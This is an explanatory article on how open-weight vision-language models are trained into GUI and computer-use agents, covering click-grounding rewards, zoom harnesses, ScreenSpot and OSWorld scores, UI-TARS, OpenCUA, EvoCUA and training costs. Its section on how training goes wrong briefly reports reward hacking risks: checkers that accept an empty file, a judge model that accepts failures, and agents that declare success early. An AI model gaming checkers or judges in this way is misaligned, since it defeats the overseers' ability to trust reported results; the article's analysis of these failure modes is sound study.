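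Suppose the model tries eight times and two clicks hit the target. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each hit an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight clicks hit or all eight miss, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The useful examples are therefore the ones the model gets right only some of the time.

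The update also needs a brake. Let $\rho_n$ be the probability of answer $n$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\big(\rho_n A_n,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_n, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_n\big)$$

Clipping keeps $\rho_n$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so there is nothing to gain from pushing a lucky click much further in one step.

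Savarese and colleagues started from two agents that other groups had already trained for GUI work, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the University of Hong Kong's OpenCUA-32B. Both are open-weight descendants of Qwen2.5-VL. OpenCUA-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 55.3% to 63.6%, though some of that gain may come from the new training data rather than the reward. Salesforce released the weights.

Adding other rewards mostly lowered scores. With the click reward alone, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its score dropped to 42.2% when Savarese and colleagues also rewarded it for predicting the box accurately, and to 46.9% when they rewarded it for writing out some reasoning before the click. But reasoning raised success from 39% to 44% in a live phone test, where the model had to consider the overall goal and its earlier actions. Qwen3-VL's scores fit this pattern, since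 its thinking versions did worse than the instruct versions on ScreenSpot-Pro but never on OSWorld.

Animations and slow rendering can leave a control's recorded box out of line with the screenshot, which makes a reward based on that box unreliable. Savarese and colleagues ran OmniParser, a program that detects controls from the image alone, and discarded any example whose recorded box didn't sufficiently overlap a detected one. In *OmegaUse*, a report on Baidu's agent of that name, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found substantial errors in nearly 40% of 1.66 million public examples. Their staff corrected boxes and descriptions by hand and kept 111,000 examples.

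Grounding training may be producing smaller gains on newer backbones. *BiGrounder* (2026) trains a model both to find elements and to describe them, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised Qwen3.5-9B from 65.2% to 65.7% and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 64.5% to 65.3%, evidently because Alibaba had already done most of this training before releasing the models.

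### Cropping and zooming

A harness can improve grounding without any training. The model first predicts a rough position from the full screenshot. The harness then crops the area around that position, enlarges it and runs the model again on the crop. If the crop starts at horizontal position $x_0$ and is $w$ pixels wide before enlargement, an answer of $u$ on the 0 to 1000 grid corresponds to $x_0 + wu/1000$ on the original screen.

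In the earlier example, a crop 960 pixels wide reduces one unit from 3.84 pixels to 0.96. The 16-pixel icon then spans almost 17 units, and an error of three units moves the click by less than three pixels, so it still lands well inside the icon. The crop also gives the model more detail if the harness would otherwise have shrunk the full screenshot. But each click requires running the model a second time, and the second run fails if the first prediction was so far off that the crop leaves out the target.

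*Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GUI-Owl-1.5, Alibaba's own open-weight retrofit of Qwen3-VL. The 32-billion-parameter instruct version scored 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming and 80.3% with it. Its backbone had scored 57.9%, so training added 15 points and zooming another 7.4. Icons gained the most. In creative software such as image editors, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 67.1% on icons and from 78.8% to 82.8% on text. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, went from 57.8% to 70.4%, almost level with the 8-billion-parameter version without zooming.

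Others have applied the idea to models they didn't train. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents a method that chooses where to focus based on what is on the screen. It raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design (CAD) programs and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results for many such methods. One of them raised OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 49.7% without changing the model's weights.

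### ScreenSpot scores up to late 2026

ScreenSpot-V2 is one of two successors to ScreenSpot. Wu and colleagues released it after finding mistakes in 11.32% of the original examples while testing OS-Atlas. It corrects those mistakes and has about 1,270 tasks.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) is a harder test, with screenshots from 23 professional applications on three operating systems. Its average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, those areas equal squares 76 and 408 pixels wide. ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots go up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, while most of those in ScreenSpot-V2 are below 2560 by 1440, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026).

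Early models scored much lower on ScreenSpot-Pro than on ScreenSpot. SeeClick, for example, fell from 53.4% to 1.1%. The percentages in the table are for a single look at the screenshot unless marked otherwise. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, for comparison, with scores from *GroundingPI* (2026).

| Model | Year | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Scores listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
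| SeeClick | 2024 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 1.1 | Cheng and colleagues; Savarese and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2024 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 18.9 | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Savarese and colleagues |
| GUI-Actor-7B (on Qwen2-VL) | 2025 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | *GUI-Actor* |
| GTA1-32B | 2025 | – | 95.2 | 63.6 | Savarese and colleagues |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B instruct | 2026 | – | 95.3 | 72.9; 80.3 with zooming | Xu and colleagues |
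| UI-Venus-2-9B | 2026 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 72.0 | Tian and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 2026 | – | 97.9 | 93.2 | *GroundingPI* |

On ScreenSpot-V2, the open models are within two points of the best closed model, and there is little room left to improve. The gap is wider on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the highest open result in the *MHVF* collection is 80.9%, by KV-Ground-8B, about twelve points below GPT-6 Astra.

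Papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same test, so comparisons between them need care. *BiGrounder* reports that the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores 64.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro without further training. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which trains agents on screens made by an image generator, reports 31.7% for the same model and 57.1% after its own training. Even after that 25-point gain, the model scores below *BiGrounder*'s figure for the original. Different prompts or image sizes could explain the gap between the two starting scores. A gain is most trustworthy when the same team measured both models in the same way.

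### Where grounding goes wrong

Icons remain harder to find than text. The label on an "Export" button describes what the button does, but to find an icon the model has to know what the picture stands for. GTA1-32B found 78.9% of the text targets in ScreenSpot-Pro and 38.9% of the icons. *AutoGUIWorld*'s training raised its model's scores to 72.0% on text and 32.9% on icons, but if anything widened the gap between them. More recent results are better. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 71.9% on icons in CAD software, up from 48.4% for its starting model.

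Professional programs also pack their controls tightly, so a click that narrowly misses its target often presses another control. Tian and colleagues distinguished between choosing the wrong region of the screen and clicking imprecisely in the right one. One experimental version of PixelOne chose a patch containing part of the target 1,070 times on ScreenSpot-Pro, but in 251 of those cases it clicked outside the target. Additional training cut these misses to 185.

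Some errors come from unclear descriptions of the target. In an example from *GUI-Actor*, the instruction is to check the shopping cart, and the page has both a cart icon in the corner and a clickable "shopping cart" in the middle. The test accepts only the icon, so clicking the other counts as an error even though it would have worked. OSWorld-G, a grounding test on Linux desktop software, includes both the original instructions and clearer rewritten ones. The 7-billion-parameter GTA1 scored 55.1% with the originals and 67.7% with the rewritten ones. A planner that writes vague descriptions could therefore lose much of the benefit of a good grounding model.

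OSWorld-G includes cases where the description matches nothing on the screen and the right answer is to decline. Both sizes of GTA1 got 0% of these right, as did most of the models Savarese and colleagues compared. GTA1's training rewards a click inside the target's box, and every example has one. An agent that wrongly expects a "Delete draft" button could click whatever looks most like one. Alibaba trained GUI-Owl-1.5 on impossible requests, and the 32-billion-parameter instruct version declined 70.4% of such requests, but the thinking version of the same size declined only 5.6%.

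### Accurate clicks, unfinished tasks

Cheng and colleagues found that better grounding went together with better results on three tests of web and phone tasks. An OSWorld experiment by Wu and colleagues partly supports this. GPT-4o completed 5.03% of the tasks alone, 9.21% when SeeClick supplied the coordinates, and 14.63% when OS-Atlas-7B did. But the agent still failed about six tasks out of seven with OS-Atlas, even though OS-Atlas found more than 80% of its targets on ScreenSpot.

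In a real task, the agent must decide which element to look for, which a grounding test specifies in advance. GUI-Actor-7B scored 88.3% on ScreenSpot, but with GPT-4o as its planner it completed six of 49 Windows tasks (12.2%), one more than the runners-up. Replacing GTA1-7B with GTA1-32B raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy by 13.5 points, but with OpenAI's o3 as the planner for both, success on OSWorld-Verified rose only from 53.1% to 55.4%.

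The difference between finding targets and completing tasks is even clearer in GUI-Owl-1.5's results. Without zooming, the 32-billion-parameter instruct version beat the thinking version on ScreenSpot-Pro by 72.9% to 57.0%, but the two scored almost the same on OSWorld-Verified, at 56.5% and 56.0%. Xu and colleagues also list EvoCUA, an open-weight agent that the Chinese company Meituan built on Qwen3-VL. It found 49.7% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets but completed 56.7% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, slightly more than either version of GUI-Owl. The office programs and browsers in OSWorld rarely require as much precision as a CAD toolbar.

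## Teaching it to carry out tasks of many steps

Unlike a grounding model, which finds a target that somebody else has described, an agent has to choose the target itself, act on it, look at the new screen and choose again, often dozens of times. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company ByteDance trained Qwen2-VL to do this in stages that most later builders have reused. The largest Qwen2-VL completed 2.42% of OSWorld's tasks, and the largest UI-TARS completed 24.6%.

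### One set of actions

Recordings of people using software come from phones, browsers and desktops, where the same operations have different names. UI-TARS represents both a click on Windows and a tap on a phone as Click(x, y). Dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting are also common to all devices. Desktops add hotkeys, double-clicks and right-clicks, and phones add long presses and the system buttons. The model can also output Finished() to signal that the task is complete, or CallUser() when a step requires a person, such as logging in.

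A shared vocabulary lets phone recordings help train a desktop agent. ByteDance needed that help because the public datasets it gathered held about 145,000 recorded phone tasks, 6,400 web tasks and no desktop tasks. Its annotators also recorded tasks on PCs, averaging 14.9 steps each.

A missing action can make whole groups of tasks impossible. An agent that can only press and release a key in one movement can't hold Shift while it clicks on several cells. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave Meituan's agent separate "key down" and "key up" actions as part of a revised action set. The revision raised the agent's OSWorld-Verified score by 4.84 points, more than any later stage of its training did.

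### Imitating recordings

At step $n$, UI-TARS receives the instruction, all its earlier thoughts and actions, the last five screenshots and the current one, $o_n$. It then writes a thought $t_n$ and an action $a_n$. If $h_n$ stands for the history it receives, imitation training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n} \log P_\theta(t_n, a_n \mid \text{instruction}, h_n, o_n)$$

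which makes the recorded thoughts and actions more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same kind of training that taught SeeClick to write coordinates, now applied to every step of a task.

Imitating actions without any reasoning works badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, fine-tuned a model directly on about 27,000 recorded desktop tasks, and it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. Recordings don't include the reason for each action, such as opening the Insert menu to look for a way to add a table.

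Recordings can also reveal where to click, because the pointer is already over the right button by the time a person clicks. A model trained on a screenshot from that moment could learn to click wherever it sees the pointer. Wang and colleagues therefore used the last visibly different frame from before the mouse began to move.

### Writing the reasoning down

The recordings contained no thoughts, so ByteDance added them. It first gave a vision-language model each recorded action and asked for the reasoning that led to it. Because the model was given the action, it could write a plausible justification that wouldn't actually lead to that action. ByteDance then had an early version of UI-TARS generate several pairs of thoughts and actions without access to the recorded action, and kept a thought only if its paired action matched the recording. The company also trained UI-TARS on about six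 million illustrated software tutorials, which explain why a user takes each step.

Written reasoning helped mainly on unfamiliar tasks. Qin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without it on three benchmarks that resembled the training data. With one attempt per step, reasoning made the results slightly worse, because the model sometimes referred to objects that weren't on the screen. Reasoning helped when the model could make 16 or 64 attempts at each step and only the best one counted. On AndroidWorld, for which UI-TARS had no matching training data, it helped considerably even with a single attempt.

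### Learning from errors and corrections

Annotators usually record clean demonstrations, so a model trained to imitate them gets no examples of what to do after a mistake. If it clicks a button that doesn't respond, it may keep clicking. ByteDance therefore ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual PCs and recorded the model's attempts. Simple rules removed runs with obvious faults, a vision-language model scored the rest, and people checked some of them. ByteDance fine-tuned the model on the remaining runs, used the new version to collect more, and repeated the cycle several times.

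Annotators also found steps where the model had gone wrong and wrote two kinds of correction. One replaced the bad action with a good one. The other left the mistake in place and showed how to recover from it. In the paper's example, the agent means to bookmark a web page but closes it, so the correct next step is to reopen the page. Fine-tuning used only the corrected steps.

### Preferring the corrected action

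Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the mistakes too. Suppose that in state $s$ the agent took the wrong action $a$ and an annotator supplied a better one, $a'$. If $r(s,a)$ is a score for how good an action is, a standard model of preferences gives the probability that $a'$ is the better action as

$$P(a' \succ a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(r(s,a'))}{\exp(r(s,a)) + \exp(r(s,a'))} = \sigma\big(r(s,a') - r(s,a)\big)$$

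where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. One could train a separate model to estimate $r$. DPO instead calculates it from how far the agent has moved from a fixed copy of itself, the version $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ that came out of fine-tuning:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,/\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)\big)$$

With this score in place of $r$, UI-TARS minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the corrected steps:

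$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,a') - r_\theta(s,a)\big)\big]$$

In a hypothetical example, the fine-tuned model chooses the wrong click with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.2. Before DPO begins, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.5, the difference between the logarithms of the ratios is $\ln 2.5 - \ln 0.5 \approx 1.61$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.616. With a larger $\beta$, the same shift would reduce the loss further, leaving less to gain from moving further from the fine-tuned model.

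| UI-TARS model | OSWorld after fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 15 steps | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| 72 billion parameters, 15 steps | 18.8% | 22.7% |

The larger model gained 3.9 points. The smaller one gained only 1.0, or about four tasks, which could be chance. Both had already learned most of what they could do from imitation. The scores may also be slightly too high, because Qin and colleagues counted the agent as judging a task impossible if it called the user or never declared itself finished. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore pass some of OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks.

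### Practice on live machines

DPO trains the model on attempts collected and corrected beforehand. In online reinforcement learning, the current model instead attempts tasks on live virtual machines, a checker scores the results, and training updates the model before its next attempts. ByteDance made this a main stage in training UI-TARS-2 (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025).

The checker depends on the task. In browser games, a script reads the score or level. When the task is to find a fact on the web, a language model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. General web tasks often have no reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself scores how well the attempt went, based on the attempt's text history and last five screenshots.

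Training maximises the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO):

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

PPO uses the probability ratio $\rho_t$, now computed for each token, and clipping in the same way as GRPO, the method Salesforce used for grounding. But PPO calculates the advantage $\hat A_t$ using a second network, the value model, which learns to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a run. The advantage reflects whether the run went better or worse than predicted, so different points in a long task can receive different amounts of credit. ByteDance set $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ above $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ so that training could raise the probability of an unusual but successful action faster.

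In early trials, the value model's predictions often moved in the opposite direction to the actual rewards. ByteDance solved this by training the value model on a fixed version of the agent before reinforcement learning began. In ByteDance's preliminary comparison, PPO then earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks UI-TARS-2 completed from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. The practice tasks were mostly in web browsers, so some of what the model learned carried over to desktops and phones. It also took fewer steps on general web tasks and wrote less reasoning at each step.

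Training one model on games, web tasks and command-line tools together was unstable and expensive. ByteDance trained separate copies from the same starting point and took a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta^{\text{merge}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \theta^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,\ \alpha_k \ge 0$$

On tasks that needed several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each.

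### Which versions of UI-TARS are public

ByteDance published weights for the original UI-TARS on ByteDance Seed's Hugging Face page, including the smallest model, *UI-TARS-2B-SFT*, and the largest, *UI-TARS-72B-SFT*. In April 2025 it released *UI-TARS-1.5-7B*, a 7-billion-parameter version of the next model, UI-TARS-1.5. That model's Hugging Face page lists its architecture as Qwen2.5-VL.

ByteDance reports that UI-TARS-1.5 scores 42.5% on OSWorld, but the public 7-billion-parameter version is much weaker. Xue and colleagues list it at 27.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The higher score probably belongs to a larger version, which the hosting company Featherless mentions in its listing *UI-TARS-1.5-7B* (2025).

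Xue and colleagues class UI-TARS-2 as closed. ByteDance built it on its own unreleased model, Seed-thinking-1.6, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Other builders can follow UI-TARS-2's published methods but have to start from a different base model.

### Demonstrations with the mistakes left in

OpenCUA, a project of XLANG Lab, Moonshot AI and several universities, made far more of this process public. People recorded 22,625 tasks on their own Windows, Mac and Linux computers, using more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The average task took 18.6 steps. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues allowed mistakes and used them to teach the model.

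Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the screenshots before and after each action. If a step was wrong or unnecessary, Claude generated an explanation, and the step was left out of training. The explanation was still used to generate the reasoning for later steps, so the model learned to detect and correct earlier errors. This reflective reasoning raised the OSWorld score of a model built on Qwen2-VL-7B from 11.5% to 15.3%, using the same recordings.

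The format of the reasoning also affected the score. Wang and colleagues wrote each training step in three forms. The shortest had only a sentence naming the action, the next added a thought, and the longest added a description of the screen. A model trained on all three scored 18.5%, compared with 13.1% for one trained only on the form with a thought. The trained model did best when it produced a thought and an action. Having it also describe the screen lowered the score to 17.6%, apparently because it described things irrelevant to the task.

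More recordings helped even when they came from a different operating system. OSWorld's machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Training on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings gave a score of 9.8% on OSWorld, and training on 10,000 Ubuntu recordings plus 17,000 from Windows and Mac computers gave 18.5%.

The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed 5.0% in the same comparison. Human demonstrations account for only part of that improvement. The team also trained OpenCUA-72B on 8,000 runs in which OpenAI's closed o3 worked with a separate grounding model, so some of its skill came from closed models even though its recipe and weights are public.

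### Tasks that come with a checker

Human recordings are slow to collect, and reinforcement learning needs a way to score new attempts. Meituan addressed both problems in EvoCUA by generating each task together with a program that checks the result. A vision-language model writes an instruction, the correct result and a program that tests for it. A virtual machine runs the program, and the model revises it until it works. Another agent then tries the task. If the program and a separate judging model often give different verdicts on whether the agent succeeded, people inspect examples. Meituan also removed tasks that were too similar to OSWorld's.

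EvoCUA first trained on about 1,000 good trajectories, enough to teach it the new action set and the habit of checking its work. It then attempted the generated tasks many times, and the team fine-tuned it on the successes, a method called rejection sampling. Most of the attempts were on tasks that it solved only some of the time. A judging model removed unnecessary steps from the successful runs before fine-tuning.

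DPO training used the failed runs. Software compared each failure with a success on the same or a similar task and found the first step where the two runs took different actions in an equivalent situation. One preference pair favoured the better action at that step, and another favoured stopping to notice the error over carrying on. UI-TARS had relied on annotators to find such errors and write the corrections.

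The table shows what each stage added to Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which starts at 41.0%.

| Stage added | Gain in points | Score on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Revised action set | 4.84 | 45.8% |
| First 1,000 or so trajectories | 2.62 | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 3.13 | 51.6% |
| DPO on errors | 3.21 | 54.8% |
| Another round of both | 1.90 | 56.7% |

The improvement came from several stages. The order of the stages may affect how much each one adds, but the same methods also added 1.8 to 3.7 points per stage to OpenCUA-72B. Extra data helps less as the dataset grows. In a separate experiment that only fine-tuned an early OpenCUA-72B on successful attempts, 20,000 samples added 2.61 points, 226,000 added 6.79 and a million added 8.12.

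Meituan's experiments with online reinforcement learning were at an early stage. Xue and colleagues noticed that the usual methods train on a whole run at once, although a working agent sees only its recent screenshots and a shortened history. They trained on individual steps instead and divided a run's advantage by its number of steps:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{\hat A_i}{T_i}$$

If a 10-step run and a 50-step run have the same positive advantage, each step of the shorter run gets five times as much credit, so training favors direct solutions. On OpenCUA-32B, this approach worked better than GRPO trained on final trajectories but needed many more updates.

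Holo3, launched by H Company in March 2026, also relies on generated practice tasks. H Company's *Introducing Holo4* describes its training as a repeating cycle that combines annotated examples with synthetic navigation tasks, based on instructions from both people and models. Another programmatic method is meant to prepare it for software those examples don't cover. H Company's *Holo3-35B-A3B* lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the backbone and offers the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company reports that this model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scores 77.8% on OSWorld-Verified. Alibaba's own scores for its mid-sized Qwen3.5 models range from 54.5% to 58.0%, so H Company's training appears to have added about 20 points, if the test conditions were similar.

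### Clicks and commands in one agent

Most of these agents act through the screen alone, even when a command would be quicker. Giving UI-TARS-2 access to a terminal and other tools raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 7.0% to 29.6%. ByteDance also found that a model trained on both interfaces did better on pure GUI tasks than one trained only on the GUI, despite having half as many GUI examples.

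Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that can choose between GUI actions and shell commands at any point. It can also output several actions together:

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \big(a_t^{(1)}, \ldots, a_t^{(K_t)}\big)$$

The harness runs all $K_t$ actions before it takes another screenshot. In the earlier spreadsheet example, the agent could choose the CSV format and accept the default settings in one batch, saving a call to the model. On computer tasks, more than 40% of the agent's outputs are batches. But if an unexpected dialog opens partway through a batch, the remaining actions could go to that dialog before the model has seen it. The action set includes a request for the user to confirm payments and other consequential steps.

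Alibaba trained Qwen-UI-Agent with online reinforcement learning on runs of more than 100 turns, with about 10,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The training system favours tasks that the model sometimes solves and replaces those it has mastered with harder ones. The agent reached 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Adding a shell to an agent doesn't automatically help. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct completed about 34% of OSWorld-Verified with GUI actions alone and about 32% when it could also run code. The model had not been trained in when to use code.

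OS-Helix trains two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, to carry out tasks of many steps. The team paired applications with real files, then had one agent explore each combination and propose a task, and another write a checker for it. Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks using both the screen and a command line. About 31,000 training samples from its successful runs remained after filtering. By imitating them, the models learned when to click, when to write code, and when to return to the screen to check the result.

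With hybrid actions, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 66.44% after imitation and online reinforcement learning, a relative improvement of 42.9% over its untrained backbone. Imitation alone gave a relative improvement of 35.0%. These figures imply scores of about 46.5% for the backbone and 62.8% after imitation. As with UI-TARS-2, reinforcement learning added a few points to an agent that imitation had already made capable. Part of the total gain may also be due to a weak baseline, since Alibaba reports higher scores for its mid-sized Qwen3.5 models.

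In early reinforcement learning runs, OS-Helix wrote more and more code while its success rate dropped. Yang and colleagues blamed the difference in length between the two kinds of action. If a click takes 20 tokens and a script takes 400, counting every token equally gives the script 95% of the weight. Their revised method, Step-balanced GSPO, combines the probability ratios by action step, so a long script no longer dominates the update.

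| System | Developer | Backbone | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | ByteDance | Qwen2-VL | Yes |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ByteDance | Qwen2.5-VL | Yes |
| UI-TARS-2 | ByteDance | Seed-thinking-1.6 | No |
| OpenCUA | XLANG Lab, Moonshot AI and others | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL | Yes |
| EvoCUA-32B | Meituan | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Yes |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Yes |
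| Qwen-UI-Agent | Alibaba | A Qwen base model | The abstract announces no release |
| OS-Helix | Shanghai AI Laboratory and universities | Qwen3.5 | Promised in the paper |

H Company also has a larger Holo3, with 122 billion parameters, which its documentation places under a licence for non-commercial research only.

### How training goes wrong

An agent can learn to repeat actions needlessly even when it trains on successful runs. If a run includes four clicks on the same spot before the task succeeds, imitation teaches the agent to click four times. Xue and colleagues found that without strict filtering, their model could click the same coordinates endlessly. It also declared success early when trained on too many examples of successful endings, and was unable to finish when trained on too few. Allowing more steps doesn't solve these problems. Raising OpenCUA-72B's limit from 50 to 100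 steps moved its score only from 44.9% to 45.0%, partly because loops used up the extra steps.

Behaviour learned by copying can fail when the screen changes slightly. Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7-billion-parameter models on OSWorld 16 times, always taking its most likely output. The starting screens differed only in small details such as the date. The model completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% in at least one of the 16 runs. It was therefore able to do many of the tasks, but a small difference could make it fail, sometimes only because it didn't press "Save".

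ByteDance collected demonstrations for UI-TARS-2 from situations the model itself had reached. As the model worked on a live machine, an annotator either accepted each action it proposed or supplied a better one. The resulting examples included the odd screens that follow an agent's mistakes, which a competent person would rarely produce.

Reinforcement learning can also reward an agent that hasn't done the task. A checker that only looks for a file called budget.csv would accept an empty one. The OS-Helix team rejected any checker that gave a reward before the agent had done anything, which removes the crudest errors but would not rule out the budget.csv checker. A model acting as judge can make the same mistake. When UI-TARS-2 judged 300 attempts that people had labelled, it scored an F1 of 83.8, where 100 would mean no errors, and it too often accepted failures as successes.

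ByteDance nevertheless found no substantial sign that the agent had learned to exploit its judge. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that rewarding a failed run still does some good because the run contains many correct steps. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring if longer training teaches the agent to produce failures the judge misses. A fixed set of 300 attempts can't rule that out.

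A model can lose other abilities while it learns to use a computer. EvoCUA-32B scored 68.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, down from 78.1% for its backbone, Qwen3-VL-Thinking. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro also fell, from 57.1% to 49.8%. Xue and colleagues mainly blamed the general examples they had mixed in, which lacked the long reasoning that the backbone had been trained on. They had originally chosen those examples for OpenCUA-72B, whose MMMU score dropped by only 1.5 points after the same training.

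Suitable general data can prevent most of the damage and may even help the agent. In OpenCUA's experiments, adding general text unrelated to computer use slightly improved performance on computer tasks. Alibaba reports that, across 13 benchmarks, Qwen-UI-Agent performed comparably to its Qwen base model on general reasoning and better on agent tasks.

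## How much data and computing the training takes

Turning a released 7-billion-parameter model into a GUI agent costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing if the first training run succeeds. Making the training data costs tens of thousands of dollars or more, but builders can download existing datasets for free. The largest open agents probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to train. Companies that run reinforcement learning on thousands of machines at once may well spend more, but they rarely publish their costs.

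### Published budgets

The projects that use the least data and computing teach grounding or single actions. Lin and colleagues used 256,000 examples for ShowUI, while *GUI-R1* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL, needed only a few thousand. Reinforcement learning gets more training from each example because the model attempts it several times.

Microsoft's Fara-7B carries out whole tasks, but only in a web browser. It was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 145,603 machine-generated trajectories (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025, *Fara-7B*). Its successor comes in three sizes, all based on Qwen3.5. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the processors and days used to train two of them. Microsoft released the weights of both generations. Wang and colleagues published the most detailed training budgets, for OpenCUA.

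| System | Backbone | Training data | Tokens | Processors and time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL | A few thousand examples | – | – | – |
| ShowUI | Qwen2-VL-2B | 256,000 examples | – | – | – |
| Fara-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 145,603 trajectories; 1.8 million samples in all | – | – | – |
| Fara1.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | About 1.95 million samples | – | 32 B200s, 4 days | 3,072 |
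| Fara1.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | Same as the 9B | – | 64 B200s, 5 days | 7,680 |
| OpenCUA-A3B | Kimi-VL-A3B | 27,804 trajectories | 20 billion | 96 A100s, 10 hours | 960 |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 27,804 trajectories | 30 billion | 96 A100s, 45 hours | 4,320 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41,428 trajectories | 200 billion | 128 A100s, 8 days | 24,576 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41,428 trajectories | 95 billion | 224 A100s, then 128 | – |
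| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | More recordings, plus 8,000 runs by o3 | 266 billion | 480 A100s | – |
| UI-TARS | Qwen2-VL | Recordings, tutorials and its own attempts | About 50 billion | – | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | A Qwen base model | Fine-tuning data, plus about 10,000 tasks with checkers | – | Up to 10,000 environments at once | – |

The A100 is an Nvidia processor from 2020, and the B200 is a much faster one from 2024, so an hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on the other. OpenCUA's trajectories came with large amounts of grounding examples and general text, which is why the token counts are so high.

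### What an example costs

Grounding examples from web pages take almost no work to collect, because the browser already has the position of each button. Examples of multi-step tasks take more work, because a person or a program has to carry out each task.

AgentNet, the dataset of human recordings behind OpenCUA, contains 22,625 tasks and cost about $32,000, or $1.41 per task. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 600 people from among students, annotation companies and the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The recruits chose tasks from a list of about 200 popular applications and websites, or invented their own with the help of YouTube tutorials. The work took six months, at roughly ten tasks an hour, and cost about $20,000. Generating the written reasoning with Claude added about 60 cents per task.

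That price doesn't cover all of OpenCUA's training data. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions were trained on 41,428 recordings, more than half of them from Ubuntu. Moonshot AI paid for the Ubuntu recordings and let the team publish 5,000 of them. XLANG Lab also credits the company with providing the training infrastructure. A university group without such a partner would have had to rent hundreds of A100s.

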